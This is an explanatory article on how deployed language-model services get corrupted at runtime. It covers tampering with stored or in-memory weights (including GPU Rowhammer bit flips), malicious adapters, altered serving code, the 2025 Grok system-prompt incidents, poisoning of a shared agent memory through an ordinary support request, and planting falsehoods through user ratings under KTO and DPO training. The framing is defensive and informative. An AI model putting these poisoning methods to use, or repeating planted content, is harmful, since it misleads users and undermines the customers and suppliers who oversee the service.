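# Runtime Model Poisoning and the Supplier's Duty to Protect Deployed AI Services

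## What is runtime model poisoning, and who controls a deployed model?

Runtime model poisoning is the corruption of an AI model that is already in service. In the strict sense, it means altering the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds) on the live system, or tampering with the code that carries text into and out of the model. In a wider sense, it also includes corruption through ordinary routes, such as updates, further training or user ratings. In both cases, the model's answers change while the service's name and address stay the same.

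Many organisations that use large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, do not run the models themselves. They send text to a supplier, which runs the model on its own computers and returns an answer. The organisation that buys the service or builds on it is the customer, and the people who use the result are the users. The supplier can be two companies, a developer that trained the model and a host that runs it. The customer cannot repair a corrupted model and may not notice the corruption. Who should protect the model therefore depends a good deal on who has access to each part of it.

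### One request

Suppose an insurance company puts an assistant on its website and rents the language model behind it. A policyholder types that a pipe has burst in the kitchen and asks whether the policy covers the floor.

The insurer's own software receives the question and adds text to it. At the top, it puts the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the policyholder never sees, such as to answer from the policy documents and never promise a payment. Below that, it adds passages from those documents. Text added this way is called augmentation data. The term also covers agent memory, the notes that an AI system keeps while it works through a task over many steps.

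The usual method for finding the right passages is retrieval-augmented generation, which the *AI Security Overview* divides into five stages. The overview is part of the AI Exchange, a free guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Before the policyholder arrived, the insurer collected its documents (ingestion), then cut them into chunks and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers (indexing). When the policyholder asks a question, the software fetches the chunks whose vectors lie closest to the question's vector (retrieval) and pastes them into the input (augmentation). The model then produces an answer from the whole input (generation). OWASP calls retrieval a second, mostly invisible input channel because the policyholder sees only the question and the answer.

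The bundle goes to the supplier, whose servers need it in readable form to process it. Software there may add instructions of the supplier's own. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next comes inference, which means running the trained model on an input to get an output. The server computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each step draws from a distribution of this form:

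p(next token | system prompt, retrieved passages, conversation so far; weights)

The input text differs from one request to the next, while the weights are the same for everyone using that version of the model. Inference only reads the weights, so the policyholder's question, however strange, doesn't change them.

Finally, the supplier's software turns the tokens back into words, may filter them, and returns the answer for the insurer's website to display. The answer may have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons underneath.

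### One update

The supplier is normally the one who changes a model's weights. Suppose it wants better answers about household damage. Its engineers collect examples of good answers and fine-tune the model, which means training it further from its current weights on this smaller set. This adjusts the weights so that answers like the examples become more probable. In preference tuning, the engineers use ratings to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. A service has a feedback loop if users' reactions shape later versions.

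Whether a customer's text is used in such training depends on the terms of the service. OWASP thinks that in the vast majority of cases it is not, reasoning that secret use can be detected and would become known. It gives no figures, and its reasoning does not apply to suppliers that openly train on feedback.

Fine-tuning produces either a full set of new weights or an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The trade publication SC Media compares an adapter to a new lens clipped onto a camera. Operators can swap adapters or merge them dynamically, so the model's behaviour can change while the large base model file stays in place.

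The engineers then test the new version. A careful supplier first sends it a small share of the traffic (a staged release) and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back (a rollback). After that, the insurer's requests go to the new weights, although the insurer's own software has not changed. Some suppliers let a customer stay on one named version (version pinning). Without pinning, the insurer may never learn of the switch. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists "silent model updates" among the provider-driven changes whose effects customers have to manage.

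An update can change a deployed model without changing its weights. The model is a bundle of files, which OWASP says include the tokenizer, vocabulary, configuration and inference code. A change to any file the model needs to run can introduce a malicious action or make the model work worse, and so can a new system prompt or a different filter threshold. OWASP advises versioning all these parts together and testing again after each change.

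### What counts as poisoning

The policyholder's answer depends on the weights, the code around them, the augmentation data and the policyholder's own words. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* calls attacks on the first two "direct runtime model poisoning". An attacker may change the model's behaviour by "altering the parameters within the live system itself" (the parameters are the weights). Or the attacker may compromise the model's input or output logic, which can change its behaviour or put the service out of action. This second kind of attack belongs in the definition because it can corrupt answers without changing the weights. For example, if someone takes over the program that passes answers back to the insurer, the policyholder with the burst pipe could get a fraudster's telephone number even though the model file passes every check.

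OWASP's catalogue has a separate entry for tampering with augmentation data because it changes a model's behaviour without altering its weights, but OWASP describes it as very similar to data poisoning. A false instruction in a stored system prompt can affect every user of an assistant for as long as it stays there.

OWASP classifies the poisoning of training data separately, as a development-time threat, meaning an attack on the places where engineers prepare data and build models, or on the companies that supply the data or models. The exception is a model that keeps training on data collected while it runs, because part of its training data is then in the runtime environment and needs protection there. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who opens fake accounts and posts favourable reviews so that a recommendation system learns to promote certain products.

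In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning more narrowly, as an attack during the training stage. An attacker who controls some of the training data commits data poisoning, and one who controls the model and its parameters commits model poisoning. NIST finds model poisoning mostly in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly. The taxonomy excludes attacks on the platform that hosts a model, which NIST treats as ordinary cybersecurity. NIST would therefore probably classify an intruder's edits to the weights on a live server, the central case for OWASP, as a conventional break-in.

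OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications has a third grouping, which makes little distinction by timing. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* put the manipulation of data for pre-training (the first, general round of training), fine-tuning and embedding (turning text into vectors) under one heading. The August 2026 edition keeps the heading, in fifth place, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now also includes "fine-tuning subversion". According to Invicti, three-quarters of the ranking is based on a vote among practitioners and the rest on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, so fifth place does not measure how often poisoning happens.

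The division by time is useful to a security team because it identifies which data store or server to guard. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can reveal that someone has edited the weights on a server, but not that engineers unknowingly trained a properly released model on bad examples. The division matters much less to the insurer, whose assistant worked on Monday and misleads people on Tuesday, because the two causes can look identical from outside. A hosted model also stays in development after its release, because every update is another round of development that goes straight into a service people are using. Both points support the wider sense of runtime model poisoning, which includes bad training data once an update, fine-tuning or feedback brings it into a live service. When the difference matters, "strict sense" means OWASP's definition.

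Prompt injection is a different attack, though users may see much the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. During inference, words in the conversation or in a document that the retrieval software fetches act as instructions. The weights do not change, and if the text was only in the conversation, the next policyholder gets the normal assistant. However, Invicti points out that an injection that reaches an agent's memory or the document store taints every later interaction that draws on the store. The attack is then also a corruption of augmentation data.

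A rough way to tell injection from poisoning is to ask the same question several times in fresh sessions, with memory and retrieved documents switched off. If the odd behaviour persists, the cause is probably in the weights, the serving code or the supplier's own instructions. If it disappears, the model may still be poisoned. Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, and the trigger may have been in one of the retrieved documents.

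Services also get worse without an attacker. A supplier may fine-tune on badly chosen examples, or load a tokenizer that does not match the weights. OWASP counts false facts in training data as poisoning only if an attacker planted them, and treats accidental ones as a real risk but outside the scope of security. That boundary is sensible for a security manual but a poor guide to what a customer needs, because intent is hard to see from outside and the policyholder's floor is uninsured in both cases. Damage without an attacker is better called "accidental degradation", but a supplier that watches only for intruders will miss it.

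### Who can change and inspect each part

OWASP lists three ways to deploy a ready-made model. The developer can host its own closed model, a hosting company can run a model whose weights the developer has published (an open-weight model), or the customer can run an open-weight model itself. OWASP says that hosting by the developer is typically the only option for the largest models. Cloud companies also sell access to other firms' closed models, and the second row of the table covers this arrangement as well as open-weight models run by hosting companies.

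| Arrangement | Who can change the weights and serving code | Who can change prompts and documents | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts its own model | The developer | The customer changes its own; the developer may add instructions | Its own prompts and documents, and the answers |
| A cloud company hosts another firm's model | The cloud company controls the running copy; the developer issues new versions | The customer changes its own; the cloud company may add instructions | The same, plus the published files if the weights are open, but not the copy in use |
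| The customer hosts open weights | The customer | The customer | The whole running service, but often not the data behind the weights |

An intruder or a dishonest employee gets the powers of whichever organisation they work from. The middle row has two such organisations on the supplier's side, and if the model is closed, the customer may not know how they divide the work of protecting it.

Self-hosting gives the customer more to inspect, but not as much as the table might suggest. The insurer could compare its file with the developer's published version and confirm that nobody had altered it since. It could not find a backdoor by reading the weights because, as OWASP notes, people cannot interpret the numbers by looking at them. A contract for a "private instance" also does not necessarily put a customer in the third row. OWASP warns that the phrase may refer only to the interface that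 receives requests, with the model itself still on the vendor's machines.

Feedback and fine-tuning each span more than one row of the table. The insurer can see its own policyholders' ratings but not those from the supplier's other customers, even if all the ratings affect the same weights. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the customer chooses the examples and the supplier runs the training, and OWASP treats the responsibility as shared. Real products often combine several of these arrangements. One request may pass through a rented general-purpose model, a classifier on the customer's own servers and a fine-tuned model that produces the vectors for retrieval. OWASP therefore recommends recording who is responsible for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

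### OWASP's rule

According to OWASP, responsibility for addressing runtime poisoning in the strict sense depends on who runs the model. If the customer runs it, the customer has to consider attackers who change the deployed model. If the supplier runs it, the supplier has to protect it, and the customer has to choose a trustworthy supplier. OWASP treats the model like other running software, for which customers already expect "any supplier to protect their running application from manipulation".

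The analogy works well for runtime model poisoning in the strict sense. Passwords, permissions and encryption control access to the weights on a server, as they do for a payroll database, and only the organisation that runs the server can manage them. The analogy fits less well when the corruption comes from training, because the host may be competently protecting a model that was already corrupted when the developer delivered it. OWASP treats that case separately, by asking who trains or fine-tunes the model, which may be a different company.

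OWASP's rule is guidance from volunteer experts and is not binding on its own. OWASP also states that "Supplier boundaries do not remove accountability", so a customer that cannot apply a safeguard itself should require the supplier to apply it and check the evidence the supplier provides.

That evidence is hard to get. OWASP warns that providers are typically "not very open about their security countermeasures", so a customer may struggle to gain enough assurance. The warning is about whether suppliers prevent poisoning while they develop a model, but a customer has the same difficulty with a model that the supplier runs, because it cannot see the servers either. OWASP advises customers to ask for the information. If the answer stays unclear, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protections or choose another supplier. With a hosted model, those protections can only work outside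 the supplier's systems. The insurer can check answers before they reach a policyholder and refuse to let the assistant approve claims, but it cannot secure the server that holds the weights.

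## How can someone alter a running model or the text it relies on?

An attacker who wants to change what the insurer's assistant tells policyholders could start in any of six places, most of them on the supplier's side. A large service runs many copies of its model at once on separate servers, and each copy normally loads its weights from a shared file when it starts.

| Point of attack | Access needed | Does the change survive a restart? | Who is affected |
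|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Permission to write to the file store, or control of the release system | Yes, because a restart loads the altered file | Everyone served by copies that load the file |
| Weights in memory | Control of the server, or in some cases a program running on the same processor | No, if the stored file is sound | People whose requests reach that copy |
| Adapters | Permission to add or replace an adapter | Yes, if the server loads it on starting | One customer, or everyone if the adapter is the default |
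| Input and output code | Permission to release serving software, or a position on the network path | Usually | Everyone whose traffic passes through the code |
| System prompt | Permission to edit the prompt or the code that assembles it | Yes | All users of the product that uses the prompt |
| Retrieved documents and agent memory | Sometimes only the ability to send a message | Yes | Everyone whose questions draw on the same store |

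### Weights in storage

Attacking the stored model file is the most powerful option because every copy of the model is loaded from it. Some engineers and automated release programs need permission to replace the file, so the attacker may be an employee or an intruder using an employee's account.

Overwriting part of the model file with random numbers would ruin the answers, and people would soon notice. A more careful attacker would replace the file with a further-trained version of the model that has the same name, size and format. This version could answer questions about burst pipes as well as the original and still contain a backdoor.

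Copies already running would continue as normal because they hold the old weights in memory and do not read the file again until they restart. The altered version could sit in storage for days, then spread as servers restart or as the supplier adds copies to handle more traffic. As it spreads, the same question could get different answers depending on which copy received it. Restarting servers, a common first response to misbehavior, would make things worse by loading the altered weights onto more of them.

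OWASP lists the alteration of live weights as a threat without giving a real case.

### Weights in memory

A running model keeps its weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Anyone with full control of the server could overwrite the weights there. Academic researchers have also studied Rowhammer, a method that needs no permission to write to the weights. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows, which may hold another program's data, and flip some of their bits between 0 and 1.

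Researchers first described Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary computers in 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make it work on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and its error correction was switched off. They tested four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip.

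They then tried four of those flips on five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts per model so that each flip hit different weights, and reported the worst result. With two of the flips, average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1%, and ResNet50's fell from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two flips made almost no difference.

The reason is the way computers store numbers. The classifiers' weights were 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the formula is:

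value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

The first exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the numbers around it. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the same weight by less than 0.1%. The two devastating flips changed the first exponent bit, and the two harmless ones changed the fraction.

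Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found in *PrisonBreak* that flipping a few bits can change a language model's behaviour with little loss of ordinary accuracy, which makes the attack harder to notice than one that leaves a classifier almost always wrong. The change lasts until the operator fully reloads the model.

Besides the model's weights, a GPU's memory holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the server has already processed. The server can reuse these results when several requests begin with the same text, such as the insurer's system prompt. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in these shared results. A flip could affect every request that reuses the damaged block without changing the weights. The error would disappear once the server discarded the block.

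#### What error correction does

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. On the A6000, it stopped the 2025 attack, which produced only single-bit flips. It also slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Cards that use GDDR memory, as the A6000 does, commonly leave ECC off by default.

This kind of ECC can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. Any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places, so a pattern with one wrong bit is closest to the correct version. A pattern with two wrong bits is recognisably invalid, but the hardware cannot determine which valid pattern it came from. A pattern with three wrong bits may be only one bit away from a different valid pattern. The hardware then changes that bit, which produces the wrong data, and reports no serious fault.

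A year after the first attack, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced enough bit flips to cause errors that ECC could not repair. With ECC off, they counted between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia workstation card, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier study. Across the four cards, two bits flipped in the same block in 387 places, and three did in two places. They then switched ECC on in an A6000 and hammered four memory banks for a day each. This caused one silent error and 94 errors that the hardware could detect but not repair, roughly one an hour, each of which made the card unusable until it was reset.

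Those proportions are fairly reassuring about the weights. With ECC on, an attacker trying to change the weights unnoticed would mostly crash the card, and the operator would then reload clean weights from storage. More worryingly, the researchers also used memory errors to take full control of the host computer. They did not alter a model, but an attacker with that much control could change the weights in memory, the serving code and any prompts stored on the machine.

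Nvidia had recommended ECC as its main defence against such attacks. According to OSG (2026), a US organisation that pools computing power for researchers, Nvidia now advises combining ECC with settings that isolate the host's memory from the card. Nvidia warns against treating ECC as a complete fix, and a driver update does not fully solve the problem either. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the company's notice to 21 August and gives 15 November as the planned release date for the exploit code.

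#### Could this happen to a hosted model?

Both attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU. The policyholder cannot do this by typing into a chat window, and neither can an insurer that only sends text to the supplier. The 2025 attack on the classifiers also relied on the attacker and victim taking turns on one GPU, with their data in the same memory bank. A supplier that reserves whole GPUs for its own model does not give strangers that opportunity, though an intruder might already have a program running on them.

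Whether these attacks work also depends on the card. The 2025 study found no flips on the A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on an RTX 3080. The 2026 attack failed on several other cards, including the data-centre models A30, L4 and L40. These cards may still be vulnerable, because their built-in defences may have resisted only the patterns the researchers tried. For now, the risk looks greatest for hosts that rent out shared workstation cards.

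As of October 2025, nobody was known to have used Rowhammer in a real attack. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025), a review of 32 papers on attacks, found no case outside academia, even though the first study, in 2014, had found the weakness in 110 of 129 memory modules. The review also criticises researchers for overestimating what attackers can do and for testing unrealistic scenarios. It came out before *GPUThor*, whose experiments ran only on the researchers' own cards and on cloud machines under their control. An attacker who can get an employee's password has little reason to use Rowhammer, which takes much more effort.

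### Adapters

An attacker can also leave the base model alone and change an adapter. In a common design, the base model contains large tables of numbers, and the adapter adds a correction to some of them. Where the base model would use a table W, the adapted model uses:

W + BA

A and B are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of width 8 can change all of them using only 65,536.

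The attacker needs permission to add an adapter or to replace the file that an existing adapter's name points to. That may be easier to get than permission to replace the base model, because a host that lets customers fine-tune its models regularly handles new adapters. The attacker could also publish a malicious adapter as a useful add-on and wait for an operator to install it.

Some hosts keep one base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each customer's requests. A corrupted adapter for the insurer would mislead only the insurer's policyholders, which makes the corruption harder for the supplier to notice. If the supplier delivers its own improvements through an adapter, corrupting that adapter would affect every customer.

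Restarting the server removes an adapter that someone loaded with a temporary command, but the server will reload any adapter on its start-up list. If an operator has merged the adapter, replacing W with W + BA, deleting the adapter file does not undo the change, and the operator has to restore the original W. If nobody has merged the adapter, the base file still matches the developer's version exactly, so inspecting that file alone would miss the problem.

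### Input and output code

The serving code handles everything that passes between the model and its users, so a small change to it can reverse the meaning of an answer. For example, the model outputs numbers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary file determines which word each number stands for. If someone swapped the entries for "covered" and "excluded" in the file used for output, the model could correctly answer that the kitchen floor is covered, and the policyholder would read that it is excluded. Someone who controls the serving code could also loosen a filter, add an instruction to every request or send some requests to a different model.

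Such changes require either permission to release serving software or control of the server. A change to the released software survives a restart and affects every customer whose requests pass through it, while a change to one running program lasts until that program stops.

OWASP also includes the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone on the network path alters messages in transit. The attacker doesn't need access to the server but must get past the encryption that normally protects the connection. The attack affects only traffic on that path. Restarting the model would not stop it, because the tampering happens outside the model.

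### System prompts

The clearest public cases of a live service going wrong in this way involve instructions. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X, and its behaviour there changed suddenly twice in 2025. Most of what is known about the causes comes from xAI's own statements.

#### May 2025

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions users who had asked about a baseball player's salary and how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name. The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

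xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for Grok's replies on X. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for changes to prompts, but whoever made this one got round it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company reversed the change and promised three measures. It would publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the person responsible.

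In a similar episode in February, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change to the prompt.

If xAI's account is right, the person behind the May change needed only the ability to edit Grok's stored prompt, without changing the weights or training anything. The edit reached Grok's users on X almost at once. A restart would not have undone it, because the serving software adds the stored prompt to every new request, but the repair was simple once xAI had found the change.

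#### July 2025

The second failure was more serious, and xAI described it as an accident. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path", meaning code that feeds into Grok's reply system, had brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed bad responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. In an August letter to members of Congress, obtained by Jewish Insider, the company again blamed an "unintended update".

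To find the cause, xAI tested Grok with parts of its instructions removed and compared the results. It singled out three passages, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

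None of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. A reviewer looking for a forbidden opinion, like the one someone had inserted in May, might well have approved them. Much of the harmful content came from users' posts, which the software passed to the model as context, and the instructions determined how closely the model would imitate those posts. xAI would have had to test the instructions together with hostile threads to catch this in advance.

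xAI paused Grok's replies on X, removed the old code and published the new prompt. It said it had "refactored the entire system". The television station KEYT reported that people could still talk to Grok privately during the pause. That fits xAI's account, since a fault in the weights would probably have affected the private chat too.

The July failure also exposed a gap in the measures that xAI had promised in May. Requiring review of every prompt edit does not necessarily catch an update to other code that restores an old prompt. Publishing prompts did not reveal the problem either. Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating that record by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. US lawmakers followed up on the other promises in questions published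 by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asking which checks xAI had actually put in place since May.

If someone altered the insurer's system prompt, only its policyholders would see the result, and the insurer could compare the text with an earlier version. If someone altered the supplier's hidden instructions instead, many companies' assistants might change at once, and the insurer would have no text to compare.

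### Retrieved documents and agent memory

Most of the attacks so far require more access than an ordinary user of the assistant has. But an ordinary message may be enough to alter stored text, because some assistants write to their own stores. OWASP gives the hypothetical example of a company whose customer support runs on several AI agents that share one store of product knowledge.

An attacker sends support an ordinary request that contains an invented return policy, such as one that lets customers return any item within a year for a full refund. One of the agents handles the request and saves a summary of it, including the false policy, in the shared store. The attacker has not broken into any system, and the agent has used only the permissions it was given.

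Later, another customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes. The software looks for the stored passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for a stored passage. The formula measures how close they are in meaning and doesn't account for who wrote the passage or whether it is true. The false summary may even score higher than the company's real policy, because it came from a customer's message and may resemble customers' questions. If the software fetches only the few highest-scoring passages, the real policy may not reach the model. If both arrive, the model has two conflicting statements from the company's own knowledge store and may repeat either one.

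Other agents go on telling customers about the false policy until someone finds the entry and deletes it. Restarting the model or replacing it with a better one does not help, because either way the model reads the same store. The damage normally stays within one company, since the supplier's other customers have their own stores. The damage could spread further if the supplier provides a memory service that several companies share.

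The attack lasts only because the agent saved the summary. OWASP therefore distinguishes manipulation within one conversation from poisoning of long-term memory, and lists a third case in which hostile text passes from one session to the next through shared state. An attacker with database access could also insert the false policy directly, but using the support form is easier.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that has answered a question with the false policy may also save a summary of that conversation, which then becomes another source for the same claim. To clean the store fully, the company has to know which entry led to which, so it needs a record of who or what wrote each one. It also has to decide which changes are false. Return policies do change, and OWASP says that telling legitimate updates from poisoned ones remains difficult at scale.

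## How can user feedback corrupt a model that keeps learning?

Someone who can only type messages and press buttons can still influence a model's weights if the supplier trains on users' ratings. The policyholder with the burst pipe might press thumbs-down because the assistant correctly said that the policy excludes the kitchen floor. One such rating has no noticeable effect. But the supplier may train the model's next version on ratings pooled from many companies' assistants, and some of the users giving those ratings may be dishonest.

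Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016, is a famous case but weak evidence about learning from feedback. Within a day of its launch, Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld reported that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If Tay merely repeated them, the attack was closer to prompt injection than to poisoning.

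### How ratings become training data

A supplier first has to decide which reactions to count. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can give to its Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers collected a million answers with their preceding conversations, and labelled each answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. They oversampled answers with hearts so that these made up 10% of the set. Hearts were therefore roughly a hundred times as common in the set as in real traffic, and a dishonest heart would have received the same boost.

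They then trained a reward model, a smaller model that predicts how likely an answer is to get a heart. In the last stage, the main model wrote four answers to each question, the reward model scored them, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely. Two other reward models, trained on paid experts' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety.

A supplier can also train on ratings without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has preferred one answer to the other. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

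L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other one (the loser).
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
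- β is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural ones.
- E means the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

The formula assumes a simple model of raters in which every answer has a hidden score r and a person prefers the winner with probability σ(r_w − r_l). Training aims to raise the average score while keeping the model close to the reference model. The best solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for r shows that an answer's score equals β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share that term, so it cancels in r_w − r_l, leaving the expression inside σ.

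When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the expression inside σ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights the most.

The formula has no term for whether the winning answer is true or who preferred it, so a false answer with a thumbs-up enters it as y_w, just as a true one would.

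Chatbot users mostly see one answer at a time, so their ratings don't come in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted the method to single up or down votes. (The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.) With the default settings, the loss is:

L = E[ 1 − σ( fβ(r − z₀) ) ], where r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

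Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference. Subtracting z₀ discourages crude changes that raise an upvoted answer's probability by disturbing everything else. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, and could match it with up to 90% fewer upvoted examples. Single votes are also cheaper and quicker to collect than comparisons, so the method is attractive to a supplier with a popular chatbot.

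KTO partly defends against bad ratings. As r moves far from z₀ in either direction, an example's effect on the weights shrinks towards zero, so training largely ignores an upvoted answer that the model has come to find extremely unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful because real feedback contains many mistakes. However, r is 0 for every answer when training begins, so this mechanism does not filter out dishonest votes at that point.

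### An attack that uses only prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit training on user feedback to make a model repeat falsehoods. The attacker chooses what to ask and how to rate the answers, but cannot directly change the answers or the dataset. This seems to limit the attacker seriously, because they can reward a false claim only after the model has made it.

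The researchers worded requests so that the model would sometimes produce a true statement and sometimes the attacker's false one. The attacker then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one. This works best when the two are about equally likely, because the attacker can't upvote a false claim the model never makes, and an upvote can't increase the likelihood of a claim it always makes. With these requests, GPT-5 produced the false version 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only in this step and did not train it on the ratings.

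For the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. Training produced an adapter and took less than an hour on one data-centre GPU. Afterwards, they asked normal questions without the attacker's special wording.

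They tried to plant claims that an invented animal called a wag exists, fake financial news such as a sudden crash in share prices, and insecure code. The code fetched data from a website without checking the site's security certificate, which could let someone on the network read or alter the data.

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% false before, 51% or 65% after | Mostly failed to appear |
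| Fake financial news | 34% false before, 80.7% after | Mostly failed to appear |
| Insecure code | 53% insecure after | 60% insecure after |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from a version of the attack in which the attacker's requests also included the question the researchers later asked. In every case, the model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a supplier that checked only general ability before release would probably have missed the attack.

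The researchers also put false answers directly into the dataset, as an insider could. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. These results show that preference tuning can change factual answers, at least in a small model, although some earlier research had suggested that it mainly affects tone and manners. The ordinary user's attack was much weaker than the insider's.

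#### How much the attack achieved

The multiple-choice questions about the wag had only two options, so guessing would give the false answer half the time. The 51% result therefore means that the model had lost its strong preference for the true answer but had not come to favour the false one. The 65% result does show a preference for the false answer, as does the 80.7% for fake news. Zephyr was already unreliable on the financial questions, though, choosing the false headline a third of the time before the attack.

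Open questions better reflect what happens in a chat, because policyholders do not give the assistant two answers to choose from. The attacks with the invented animal and the fake news mostly failed on open questions. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples and poisoned up to 40% of them, so even 2,000 dishonest ratings were not enough. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, the false content appeared in only 16% of open answers, and an attacker who needs to supply half of all the ratings is not much like an ordinary user. Hillel and colleagues expect still larger numbers of ratings to close the gap, but that one test is weak evidence for their prediction.

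Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model had already seen plenty of it in its original training, so the ratings only had to make the model favor one familiar way of coding over another. If so, the insurer should worry less about users teaching its assistant an invented clause than about users making it more likely to say "yes, that is covered," which it already tells many people.

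The attack was also much weaker with DPO than with KTO. Using the same data as the invented-animal experiment, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to the KTO result, which is hard to accept when the KTO figures were 51% and 65%. They tested no commercial services and acknowledge that suppliers may have private safeguards. Their experiments show that the attack is possible in small open-weight models, and they informed the major suppliers about it.

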